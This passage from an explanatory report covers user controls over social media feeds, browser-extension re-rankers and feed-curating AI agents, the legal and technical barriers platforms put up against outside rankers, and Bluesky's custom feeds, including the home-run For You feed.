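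They also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers log books. They trained a recommender on the original data and on versions in which a group of mainstream readers had added niche books and authors to their shelves. The niche readers' recommendations improved significantly, while overall accuracy barely changed. But the group included 80% of the readers whose main interest was the 30 most popular books, which is far more people than a real campaign is likely to recruit.

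These campaigns are usually protests against the platform, but in the model they often help it by raising engagement. Anyone with a bad motive can use the same mechanism, and Fedorova and colleagues mention bots and coordinated negative reviews.

### The tools that platforms added in 2025 and 2026

Following an account used to be a fairly direct way to choose what appeared in a feed. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted in a June 2026 post that as recommendations took over, "that tool quietly stopped working" (quoted in Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026). The post was about new controls that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn a request in ordinary words into a change in the ranking.

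Instagram users can edit the topics that shape their recommendations with a feature called "Your Algorithm". Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains that a user can open a list of topics the company's AI has inferred she cares about, then remove some, add others or type in what she wants less of. Instagram launched the feature for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. A change in one place applies to all three, and some recommended posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that shows which interest led to them.

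Threads, Meta's rival to X, introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026. A user writes a public post that starts with those words and asks to see more or less of something. Her feed then changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Other people can repost her request to apply it to their own feeds. But asking in public is awkward when the subject is personal, such as divorce. In June Threads added "Your Algo", which keeps requests private, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article.

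In October Meta brought "Your Algorithm" to Facebook. Users can describe what they want in their own words, and the system may ask follow-up questions. Meta says recommendations adapt within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

| Tool | What the user does | How long a request lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook, "Your Algorithm" | Edits topics or describes preferences in words | No stated limit |
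| Threads, "Dear Algo" | Publishes a request | Three days |
| Threads, "Your Algo" | Makes a private request | One, three or seven days |
| TikTok, "Manage Topics" | Moves sliders for broad topics and filters keywords | No stated limit |
| Meta's "snooze" for suggested posts | Turns off recommended posts in the feed | 30 days |

Other services have similar tools. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* reports that YouTube has tested a prompt called "Your Custom Feed". Instagram lets people clear their recommendations, but SWGfL, a British online safety charity, notes that the feed then starts personalizing from their behavior again.

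These tools are a real improvement, because a typed request contains something that clicks don't reveal. Someone who can't stop watching a topic, the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, can now say so. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes a reporter who asked for snowboarding and found that the next visit to Reels opened with a clip labeled "snowboarding". (It was actually skiing.)

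These tools accept only some requests. When an Engadget reporter asked Instagram for "posts from people I follow", it returned "no results found". A request for fewer "ads" got the same message, although the tool did accept a request for less "sponsored content". Instagram does have a separate feed of followed accounts, and Mosseri says the company is working on requests for particular people, moods and types of content. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports that, according to the head of Threads, the service also rejects some requests, including those for posts that its rules don't allow.

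Topics are also a crude way to describe what somebody wants. A user who asks for more baseball may want careful analysis of pitching, but the ranking model may rank videos of fights first. Her request changes which posts are considered, but the platform owner's scoring formula still determines their order.

Meta also decides how much weight a "Dear Algo" request gets against its other predictions about a user. PPC Land's *meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta did not disclose how it weights these requests or what happens when they expire. To make a change last, Social Media Today suggests the old method of following more accounts and topics. The short time limits suit a live basketball game or a television series that a user is still watching, but not someone who wants less celebrity gossip permanently.

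Meta also benefits from what users tell these tools. Mosseri called giving people this control "in our best interest as a business", and TechCrunch described it as a way to increase engagement. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize both posts and advertisements. This shows that what people tell Meta's AI has commercial value, though the announcement wasn't about "Your Algorithm". Instagram and Threads gave no figures in their announcements on how many people use the tools or whether they like their feeds better afterward.

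Some older controls go further because they bypass the ranking model. Meta's *User Control* lists a newest-first view of posts from followed accounts, a feed of chosen favorites, and a list of words to hide. Users have to find these settings and, for the separate feeds, choose them over the one the app opens with.

### Rearranging the feed on the user's own device

Device-side re-ranking doesn't need the platform's cooperation. The platform sends its feed as usual, and software on the user's computer reorders the posts or hides some of them before she reads them. The LessWrong commenter who blanked out YouTube's home page used a very simple form of this, a style sheet that hid parts of the page.

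A full re-ranker takes several steps, starting with reading the posts. When a user opens a social network in a browser, the server sends a page with a program that requests a batch of posts, receives them as structured text, and builds a block on the page for each one. A browser extension, a small program that the user adds to the browser, can run its own code on the same page. It can read the finished blocks, including the text, the author and the number of likes, or it can read the batch as it arrives, before the site draws anything. Reading the batch gives cleaner data, but either method can break whenever the company changes its code.

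The extension then scores each post. A simple one might count words on a list, and newer ones can send the text to a language model. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the newer kind and applies it to people's own X feeds. The model labels how strongly each post expresses each of 19 basic values from a well-known psychological theory, such as caring, achievement and novelty. The score is a weighted sum like X's, except that the user chooses the weights and the terms describe the post instead of the user's predicted reaction to it.

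Suppose she gives caring a weight of 2 and novelty a weight of −1. A post about neighbors repairing a roof, labeled 3 for caring and 0 for novelty, scores 6. A prank video labeled 0 and 4 scores −4. (The labels are hypothetical.)

Finally, the extension moves the blocks into their new order. It has to hold the feed back until the scores are ready, or posts will jump around while she reads. As she scrolls, the site requests another batch and the process repeats. If the best post of the day is in the fourth batch, the extension can't put it first without loading four batches in advance.

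The new order can be very different from the old one. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.06 with X's order. The re-ranked feed and X's feed put a given pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants could recognize which feed matched their settings, though less easily when they adjusted many values at once.

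### What a re-ranker can't reach

An extension can work only with the posts the platform has sent, about 35 at a time on X. Suppose a pool of 1,000 posts includes ten about the town where a user grew up, and X's formula gives them no special treatment. There is a 70% chance that none of the ten is among the 35, in which case the extension cannot show her any of them, however well it scores posts.

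How much this matters depends on how good the platform's selection is. The table extends the earlier calculation. The platform sends its top 35 of 1,000 posts, and the extension picks the best of those with a ranker whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with what benefits her. The calculation assumes the two rankers make unrelated mistakes. Benefits are again in standard deviations above the average post.

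| Platform's correlation with her benefit | Platform's top post | Extension's pick from the 35 | Her ranker's pick from all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| −0.2 | −0.65 | 0.58 | 1.62 |

When the platform is mildly helpful, the extension does as well as a ranker with access to the whole pool, because the 35 posts have already passed one useful test and the extension adds another. This suggests that outsiders don't always need full access. When the platform's selection works against the user, which is when she most needs re-ranking, the extension still keeps the feed from being harmful, but she loses almost two-thirds of what full access would have given her.

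These numbers are for a single pick. If she reads all 35 posts, reordering them changes only when she sees each one, so the extension has to hide some to change what she reads. It can load more batches to have more posts to choose from, but that takes time, and the site may treat the extra loading as unusual activity.

An extension also changes the data the platform collects. If it moves calmer posts to the top and the user likes them, X records those likes and may send more posts of that kind, so the extension and X's algorithm could end up helping each other. But X may equally misinterpret the user's behavior, because its model has no data showing that other software changed the order of the posts.

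The biggest practical obstacle is the phone, whose operating system keeps apps separate, so a user can't add an extension to the Instagram app as she can to a website. The app encrypts its traffic, and many apps won't connect through a program that tries to decrypt it. Android's accessibility features, built for tools such as screen readers, let an approved app see what is on the screen but not cleanly rearrange another app's feed. A user can open the website in a mobile browser that supports extensions, but most people won't give up the app for that. Anyone who distributes a modified version of the app risks legal trouble with its owner.

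### AI agents that read the feed for her

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as opening a site, reading it and deciding what to do next. An agent that works through the browser or the screen needs less custom code than an extension because it can handle changes to a page's layout. *Teachable Agents for End User Empowerment in Personalized Feed Curation*, an essay published by the Knight Institute, argues that platforms' one-size-fits-all rules marginalize people who don't fit the norm, and examines agents that users could teach to curate their feeds.

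Agents also save users from having to look at a post to learn that it's worthless. An agent can scroll through 1,000 posts while the user does something else and report the five that matter to her. But it can only choose from the posts the platform sends to her account. Unless the language model runs on her own device, the agent also has to send her friends' posts to the company that runs the model.

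Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want agents to look beyond any single platform. Their example is a user who wants a quiet, vegetarian-friendly dinner near Shinjuku in Tokyo after 9pm. Her agent might ask a booking service only about free tables, a local friend only about the atmosphere, and a vegetarian community only about the food. It would keep a record of what it told each of them, show her where they disagreed, and let her say whom to trust next time. Yuan and colleagues would judge such an agent by a formula of roughly this form:

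Value = usefulness − a × cost − b × loss of privacy − c × delay − d × risk of bad sources

The letters a to d set how much each drawback matters. The paper warns that an assistant can sound as if the user is in charge while a platform still decides which options it can consider. A small test on difficult restaurant requests from the review site Yelp kept the ranking model the same and varied how the agent gathered information. Choosing sources carefully and limiting what the agent told them gave the best overall balance. This fits the idea that access matters more than the model, but it was a proof of concept in a paper arguing for that position. Finding a restaurant is also much easier than running a social feed, because restaurants want strangers to find them, whereas a friend's posts may exist only inside one network.

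The company that ranks a user's feed may also supply her agent. Meta launched Muse, an agent that can send emails, book travel and make purchases, in the United States in September 2026, a month before Facebook got "Your Algorithm". If the same company's agent reads the feed for her, she has a more convenient interface but no independent check on the ranking.

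## How platform owners block ranking by outsiders

An outside ranker needs posts to rank and a place to show the results, and on a closed platform the owner controls both. Owners have closed or repriced their APIs, banned automated reading in their contracts, put technical barriers around their sites, and sued or threatened people who got past those barriers. They often combine these measures, so a developer who gets around one still faces the others.

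### Closing or repricing the API

Twitter used to let other companies build apps for reading and writing tweets. Two of the best known, Tweetbot and Twitterrific, showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order, without Twitter's ranking or advertisements. In January 2023 Twitter cut off such apps without warning, saying only that it was enforcing long-standing rules. It then changed its developer agreement to ban developers from using Twitter's material to build a "substitute or similar service or product", according to PhoneArena's *Twitter officially updates developer agreement banning third-party apps*.

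X still has that clause in its agreement for pay-per-use developers. It is broad enough to rule out most outside feeds, since an app that shows X's posts in a better order is a similar product almost by definition. Developers also need X's approval for how they use the posts, and may alter them only to format them for display. X can change or withdraw any part of the API, and developers must then adapt at their own expense. X accepts no liability for any resulting damage.

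Price is the other obstacle. Twitter ended most free access in 2023, and Just Security's *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market* says the new terms and costs effectively shut down many outside services. Block Party, an app that hid abusive accounts from its users' feeds, stopped working on Twitter that year. TechRadar's *X is ramping up the cost of its basic API tier* reports that X later raised the price of its basic plan from $100 to $200 a month, for 15,000 posts. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) reports that X replaced its flat-rate plans with pay-per-use pricing in April 2026.

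Developers now pay X half a cent for each post they read, down from 1.3 cents on the $200 plan. Those who want to read more than 3 million posts a month have to apply for an "Enterprise" plan. The table shows what supplying a feed would cost under these rules if no two users needed the same posts.

| Posts read per user per day | Monthly cost per user | Users before the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (one batch on X) | $5.25 | 2,857 |
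| 300 | $45 | 333 |
| 1,000 | $150 | 100 |

X seems to charge a developer only once for reading the same post repeatedly within a day, so the actual bill would be lower if users follow the same accounts. The cap would still keep an outside feed small, and X's agreement limits these plans to hobbyists, prototypes and apps with few users.

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, also began charging for its API in 2023, at $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Christian Selig, who made the popular Reddit app Apollo, calculated that the app would owe about $20 million a year, or $2.50 a month for an average user. Selig had about 30 days to adapt and closed Apollo on 30 June. Thousands of forums went private in protest. Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities but kept its prices. A few other apps, including Relay and Narwhal, survived by charging subscriptions, which suggests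 that the short notice hurt Apollo about as much as the price did.

### Contracts that ban automated reading

A developer can avoid the API by writing software that reads the website, as browser extensions and AI agents do. Most large platforms forbid this in their terms of service, which every account holder accepts. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a summary of the terms that took effect on 9 October 2026, lists liquidated damages (a penalty agreed in advance) of $15,000 per million posts. That is three times what X charges for a million posts through the API. Because X sets the amount per million posts, the clause is a much greater risk for bulk collectors than for one person with a script.

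A user who installs a re-ranker may break the platform's terms of service, even if the developer never had an account. The owner's simplest response is to close her account. This threat works better on a social network than on a weather site, because she can't easily replace the account if all her friends are on that network. The owner can also sue the developer, arguing that the tool induces users to break their contracts.

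### Technical barriers and login walls

The mildest technical measure is a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated programs, or crawlers, that a site's owner wants to keep out. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported that Amazon had added six AI-related crawlers to its file. A crawler can ignore the file, so it stops only companies that choose to respect it.

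A login wall is harder to get around. On 30 June 2023 Twitter stopped showing posts to people who had not logged in. The next day Musk limited most unpaid accounts to reading 600 posts a day, and blamed companies that were scraping Twitter's data. Twitter soon loosened both measures. While the login wall lasted, anyone who wanted to read posts needed an account, which Twitter could close. The daily limit would also have hurt a re-ranker more than an ordinary reader, because an extension that loads 1,000 posts to find the best 35 would reach the limit before it finished.

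Owners can also try to detect and block outside software. In August 2025 Amazon put up a barrier against Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent from the start-up Perplexity. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier. A well-funded opponent can probably keep evading such barriers for a long time, which helps explain why owners turn to the courts.

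### Unfollow Everything and Zuckerman v. Meta

Facebook users can unfollow a friend without ending the friendship. Someone who unfollows every friend, group and page has an almost empty feed but can still visit people's pages. Unfollowing hundreds of accounts by hand is tedious, so Louis Barclay, a British developer, wrote a browser extension called Unfollow Everything, which only automated Facebook's existing unfollow button. In 2021 Facebook threatened legal action and closed Barclay's accounts, and he withdrew the tool.

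Ethan Zuckerman, who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version that would also let volunteers share data with a study of how turning off the feed affected them. He expected the same threat from Meta and held the tool back. On 1 May 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute sued Meta on his behalf, asking a federal court in California to rule in advance that releasing the tool was lawful.

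The main argument relied on Section 230, the 1996 law best known for protecting platforms from liability for what their users post. A less famous clause, Section 230(c)(2)(B), protects those who give people the technical means to restrict access to material. The material has to be of a kind that the provider or user considers obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". The argument runs as follows:

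1. The law treats makers of filtering software as service providers, so Zuckerman qualifies for protection.
2. The extension gives users a technical means to restrict what reaches them.
3. Users may decide for themselves what they find objectionable, including a whole feed.
4. Meta therefore can't hold Zuckerman liable for offering the tool, even for breach of contract.

In its *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), EFF, a digital rights group, argued that Congress's stated findings and the law's history support this reading. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, had also given this reading some support in 2009, when it used the clause to protect an antivirus company from a lawsuit by a firm whose programs the company had blocked. But in 2019 the same court held that the clause doesn't cover blocking a competitor's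 product for anticompetitive reasons.

The third step looks weakest because a court could doubt that a user who unfollows everyone finds her friends' posts objectionable. She may like most of them and just want fewer. The fourth step would also extend the law, from blocking lawsuits by companies whose products were filtered out to overriding a platform's contract with the filter's author.

The court dismissed the case without prejudice on 22 November 2024, so Zuckerman could file it again. The Knight Institute's lawyers said afterward that the court wanted him to write the tool first. The Institute now lists *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* as concluded, so the case ended without a decision on whether the clause protects tools like this one.

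A win would have given developers only limited protection. The clause shields them from liability, but Meta could still have closed Zuckerman's account or redesigned the site to break the extension. The clause also covers tools that restrict access, so it fits software that hides posts much better than a ranker that adds posts the platform left out.

### AI agents inside users' accounts

Owners have also used laws against hacking, mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in the United States, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied it to a service that showed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. Power Ventures had run a promotion that caused messages to go out to its users' friends on Facebook, and it continued after Facebook demanded in a letter that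 it stop. The court held it liable even though its users had given permission, on the view that a user can't authorize an outside service to enter her account once the platform has refused.

An AI agent that shops or reads a feed for a user seems to be in much the same position. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Comet's agent was using customers' accounts without identifying itself, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026).

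The court based its decision on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. When the user asks the agent to find something, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court reasoned that the hacking law applies to people, that the agent is a tool, and that the customer is the one who uses it to enter Amazon's computers. It noted that *Power Ventures* had mostly concerned authorization and had assumed that the company had access.

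The judges also pointed out that under Amazon's reading of the law, customers might be committing a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. They gave little weight to Amazon's claim that the agent might pick a worse price or product, partly because customers had chosen to use the agent.

The ruling helps feed tools that run on the user's device. The court also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case in which a lower court declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that logged data Facebook had already sent to its users. A re-ranker that only rearranges posts after they arrive is closer to that extension than to Power Ventures. An agent that logs in from its maker's servers is at more risk. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns developers about this difference.

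The decision is narrow, however. It concerned a temporary order and one set of facts, and the judges stressed that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. It binds only the federal courts in the Ninth Circuit's nine states, and X requires most of its users to bring disputes in Texas, which is not one of them.

On 10 September the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating terms they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity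 of misleading the appeals court. An owner that loses under the hacking law can therefore still refuse outsiders by combining a contract with a technical block.

Meta has been on both sides of this dispute, since it threatened a developer whose software pressed buttons for Facebook users and now has its own agent that does the same for Amazon's customers.

### Advertising, cost, spam and AI training

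Amazon objected to Muse partly because agents bypass its store's personalization and show customers products that ignore their history, which is a complaint about outsiders replacing the owner's ranking. Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect. Its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion and depends on shoppers who browse, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. An agent that goes straight to a product may skip the advertisements. Amazon also makes rival assistants, including Rufus, which recommends items and manages carts, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

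Advertising pays for the service that an outside ranker relies on, so losing it justifies a fee, or a rule that outside apps must carry the platform's advertisements. It doesn't justify refusing everyone, and the fee should be related to the loss. In 2021, the last full year before Musk bought it, Twitter took in $5.08 billion from about 217 million daily users, or roughly $2 a month each. At X's current price, $2 buys 400 posts, or about 13 a day. American users and heavy readers brought in several times the average, but that would still be well below the $45 a month that 300 posts a day now cost.

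Server costs justify charging for requests and limiting them. In its *Developer terms*, X says its rate limits ensure fair use of data and help fight spam. An app that people use to read posts instead of the official one makes many of the same requests, so it may add little to the total. Re-ranking posts on the user's device adds almost no requests unless it loads extra batches.

The spam argument applies mainly to software that can post or send messages. Facebook had good reason to object when Power Ventures' promotion sent messages to people who hadn't asked for them. A ranker only needs to read, and a platform can let software read without letting it post or send messages.

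Security is a stronger argument against agents, which can spend money and change settings. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon warned of "potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The appeals court had found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. It still seems reasonable to require agents to identify themselves so that the owner can trace any damage. But an owner can also use that identification to block every agent, which gave Perplexity a reason not to provide it. Requiring identification is fair only if the owner can't refuse an agent just for identifying itself.

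Amazon's spokesperson argued that agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. That argument is fair for a shop with plenty of competitors but weaker for a social network, because a user can't read her friends' posts elsewhere if they publish them in only one place. By the same reasoning, a small new network that refuses access does much less harm than a dominant one.

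Platforms also want to sell their data to AI companies. In June 2025 X barred developers from using its posts to train large AI models, and observers expected it to start selling training rights, according to TechBriefly's *X bans AI training on platform content* (2025). Reddit had already made such a deal with Google, and it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's crawlers had accessed the site more than 100,000 times. X's users grant it a license to train AI on their posts without paying them.

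A ban on training and resale is enough to protect these deals. A ranker can work without training a large model, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed by having an existing language model label posts. X already has separate clauses against AI training and against similar services, so it could drop the clause against similar services without weakening the one against training.

### Cambridge Analytica and other people's data

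The strongest reason to restrict outsiders is privacy, and Cambridge Analytica is the best-known case. In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data through a Facebook personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook's API let an app collect information about the friends of anyone who installed it, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used it to build profiles of American voters. Newspapers exposed the scheme in 2018, and Just Security cites the scandal as one reason Meta became more closed.

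More than 99% of those people had never agreed to anything. Missing consent is a serious problem for middleware because a feed consists almost entirely of other people's posts. When a user gives an outside service access to her feed, she might also hand over a cousin's photographs or a friend's account of an illness, which they may have meant only for people they know. Her consent covers her own likes and settings, but it can't cover what others shared with her in confidence.

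A platform owner is justified in refusing to give outside companies friends-only posts and private messages unless the people who wrote them have agreed. It can also refuse developers who have misused data before. But this reasoning doesn't extend to public posts, which strangers can already read. For those, the owner should set conditions, such as the ones in X's agreement. Developers must delete a post within 24 hours of a written request, keep the data secure, and not try to infer private facts about users.

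Written conditions are not enough, though. Facebook's rules forbade Kogan to pass the data on. When Facebook learned in 2015 that he had done so, it asked for written assurances that the data had been deleted but didn't check them properly. A platform that opens its data needs audits and real penalties, which a small network may struggle to afford.

Reaction data needs similar care, because a list of who liked which posts can reveal a person's religion, health or politics. But a ranker needs to know what other people enjoyed. A platform could supply totals, or results for large groups of similar users, without naming anyone. Outsiders would get less information than the owner has, but still a useful amount.

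Software that runs on the user's device raises few privacy problems, because nobody receives a copy of the user's friends' posts unless the software sends them to an outside language model. The original Unfollow Everything didn't need to collect friends' posts, so privacy doesn't explain why Facebook stopped it.

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political ads that volunteers had seen. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission after Cambridge Analytica. A Commission official criticized this justification, writing to the company that the settlement did not prevent it from allowing good-faith research in the public interest.

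### Who gets to change the rules

The writer Cory Doctorow gives the critics' broader reply in *Configurability for Me, But Not For Thee*, on the blog Pluralistic. A grocer has to send staff around with new stickers to change prices, while an online shop can change every price at once. Doctorow uses the word "twiddling" for platforms' constant adjustment of prices, rankings and fees, which users and sellers struggle to detect. He writes that people could once respond with their own software, as they still do with ad blockers, but now they risk a lawsuit.

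Doctorow blames this on "IP law", by which he means any law that gives a company power over what its rivals, critics or customers do. The term usually has a narrower meaning, and the cases here mostly involved contracts and hacking laws. But platforms do have more power than outside developers. X has changed its weight for "not interested" several times since August, while its developers work under an agreement that it can alter or end. In 2023, Twitter cut off outside apps before it updated the agreement.

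Doctorow accepts that platforms improve through the same constant changes that make them worse, and he doesn't want to ban changes altogether. He wants users to have the right to change the software they rely on, and to leave with their data if that isn't enough. He also wants strong privacy laws. Legislators and courts would then set the limits on sharing friends' data, and a platform owner that earns more by refusing access would no longer decide alone what privacy requires.

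## How outsiders rank posts on an open network

A social network carries posts between people and chooses which posts each person sees. On a closed platform one company does both jobs, so a developer who wants to offer a better selection has to get the posts from a reluctant owner. The case for open networks rests on the idea that different people could do the two jobs.

### Separating the filter from the network

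In 1997 Paul Resnick and Hal Varian introduced a collection of articles on recommender systems in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They discussed how a recommendation service could be separate from the items it recommends and fund itself through subscriptions, advertising or fees from the items' owners. One system in the collection, GroupLens, worked on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that no company owned. Readers rated messages from 1 to 5, and a separate service compared their ratings to predict which new messages each reader would like.

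Richard Reisman, a technologist who has long argued for independent filtering services, argues that the split also makes economic sense because posting has strong network effects and filtering has weak ones. A user has to be on the same network as her friends to read their posts, but she doesn't need to use the same filter, just as two people can email each other while using different spam filters. Competition to carry posts therefore tends to leave a few large networks, while many filters could survive on one network. If Reisman is right, a network's size doesn't justify letting only its owner rank its posts.

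In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama turned the idea into a policy proposal called middleware, which would let users choose among competing filters. The group worried about the power of a few companies over political debate. It doubted that breaking them up would help for long, since network effects would soon produce another dominant company, and it didn't want the government to decide what feeds should contain. Middleware could do as little as add labels, such as a warning on a disputed claim, or it could take over the ranking entirely and leave the platform only to carry the posts. The group expected that platforms would cooperate only if the law required it.

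Filtering has its own network effect, because good recommendations depend on other people's reactions. Suppose 50 people on a network share a user's taste for medieval music, and a new filter has attracted 1% of the network's users. If that filter learns only from its own users, it will have an average of 0.5 such people to learn from. The network owner's filter learns from all 50, so it gives better recommendations and keeps more users. The newcomer may never catch up, even though nobody needs to use the same filter as their friends.

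Public reactions remove much of this advantage. If everyone can read who liked what, the new filter can learn from all 50 people on its first day, when it has only one user. The network effect still exists, but it comes from the shared data and benefits every filter equally.

Bluesky is an open network for short public posts, where about a million people like something each day. Likes there are public records, as posts are, which reduces privacy because anyone can compile a list of what a person has liked. X has hidden its users' likes from other people since 2024, which protects users' privacy but also stops outsiders from learning from those likes.

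Public likes show only some of people's reactions to posts. People also read some posts to the end and scroll past others, and usually only the company that runs the app can record this.

### How a custom feed works

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a set of published rules that lets independently run services exchange posts, likes and accounts. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Graber, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), the company's own account of the design, lists users' control over what they see among the design's goals. The main tool for this is the custom feed, a ranking that anyone can publish and any user can add to the app.

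Based on AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, a post gets from its author to somebody else's custom feed as follows:

1. The author's app saves the post as a record on her personal data server, a computer that stores everything she publishes in standard formats. Bluesky runs many of these servers, but anyone can host one, and she can move her data to another. Each record has an identifier that includes her account's permanent ID.
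2. Other computers collect new records from all the data servers and merge them into one live stream, which developers call the firehose. Anyone can connect to it and receive every post, like and follow on the network.
3. The developer's feed server listens to the stream and stores whatever its ranking needs.
4. When a reader opens the feed, Bluesky's server looks up the address of the feed server and sends it a request. The request carries a signature that proves which account is asking, so the feed can give each reader different posts.
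5. The feed server chooses posts by any method the developer likes and returns a list of their identifiers in order. The documentation calls this list a skeleton.
6. Bluesky's server fills in the text, authors' names and number of likes, and sends the finished feed to the reader's app.

A simple feed needs very little code. AT Protocol's *Write a Custom Feed* uses a single file to build one that collects posts about goblins, gremlins, wizards and chaos and ranks them newest first. The program checks each new post for those words, adds matches to the top of a list of up to 1,000 post identifiers, and removes deleted posts. When a reader opens the feed, it sends the first 50 identifiers and a marker for where to continue if she scrolls further.

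This arrangement avoids problems that outsiders face on closed platforms. The feed server sends only identifiers, so it doesn't have to store or deliver pictures and videos. The developer doesn't have to build an app or persuade anyone to install it, because the feed appears as another tab in Bluesky's own app, including on phones, where a browser extension can't help. The developer also doesn't need the approval X requires.

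An outside ranker on Bluesky can also search the whole network, which a browser extension can't do. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed for academics that has more than 1,000 daily users. The feed searches everything posted by the people a reader follows and looks for posts about new papers.

Many people have built custom feeds, and one survey covered 88,302 of them. Researchers have also built feeds and randomly assigned Bluesky users to them. Northwestern (2026) reports the results of one such experiment.

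### For You, a feed on a home computer

A developer known as spacecowboy runs For You, one of the most popular custom feeds. It finds people who liked the same posts as the reader and shows her other posts they liked recently. GroupLens did something similar on Usenet, but it had to ask its users for ratings.

Suppose a reader has liked three posts. Ana liked all three, Ben liked only the first, and Carla liked only the second. Since then, Ana has liked a post about bridges, and Ben and Carla have both liked a joke. In a simple version of the method, a person's like is worth one point for each like they share with the reader. The bridge post gets 3 points and the joke gets 2, so the bridge post ranks first even though fewer people liked it. The software can do this without analyzing the content of the posts.

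Spacecowboy's *Serving the For You feed* described in April 2026 how a single program on a gaming PC in their living room does nearly all the work of running the feed. The program reads posts, likes and reposts from the public stream and keeps the last 90 days in a 419-gigabyte database. It holds the data it uses most in about 50 gigabytes of memory, so it rarely has to wait for the disk. A small rented server gives the feed a public address, receives requests from Bluesky and passes them on to the PC. The server also checks who sent each request, because doing that from the PC would reveal the home's internet address. A battery can keep everything running for four or five hours if the power fails.

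About 72,000 people load the feed each day, making about 22 requests each, or 1.6 million in total. At the busiest times, this uses 37% of the PC's processor. Spacecowboy estimates that the PC could serve three times as many users, or about 30 times as many with settings that need less computation and make the recommendations only slightly worse. That is more than 2 million people, twice the number who like something on Bluesky on a given day, so in theory one home computer could provide a personalized feed for the whole network.

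For You costs about $30 a month to run: $20 for electricity, $7 for the rented server and $3 for web addresses. That is 0.04 cents per daily user. At X's current price for outside developers, $30 would buy 6,000 posts, or one post a month for every 12 of For You's users.

The comparison makes For You look somewhat better than it should, because it leaves out what Bluesky pays to store and deliver the posts and the unpaid work of spacecowboy, who has turned down offers of money. But the gap is too large for these omissions to explain most of it. A simple method that one person can run at home became a serious alternative to the company's own feed mainly because its developer could read everyone's likes for free and show the results in the official app. This is probably the clearest case so far for the view that access matters more than the model.

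Once everyone has the same access, the ranking model matters again. Bluesky's recommended feed, Discover, draws on the same posts and likes as For You, yet some people strongly prefer one to the other. bskycheck's *Top Bluesky custom feeds this week*, which lists the feeds that gained the most likes in seven days, ranked For You first and Discover third. Likes are only a rough sign of popularity, since people can like a feed without reading it.

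Spacecowboy can also run experiments, which only the owner can do on a closed platform. For You records which posts it sent to each reader, then checks the public stream for her likes on them. It also receives a signal when she presses "show more like this" or "show less like this". In a test of more than a month, a new version of the algorithm got 5.7% more presses of "show more" and 5.2% fewer of "show less" than the old one. Readers pressed "show less" about four times as often as "show more", so a feed that learned only from likes would miss a lot of their feedback.

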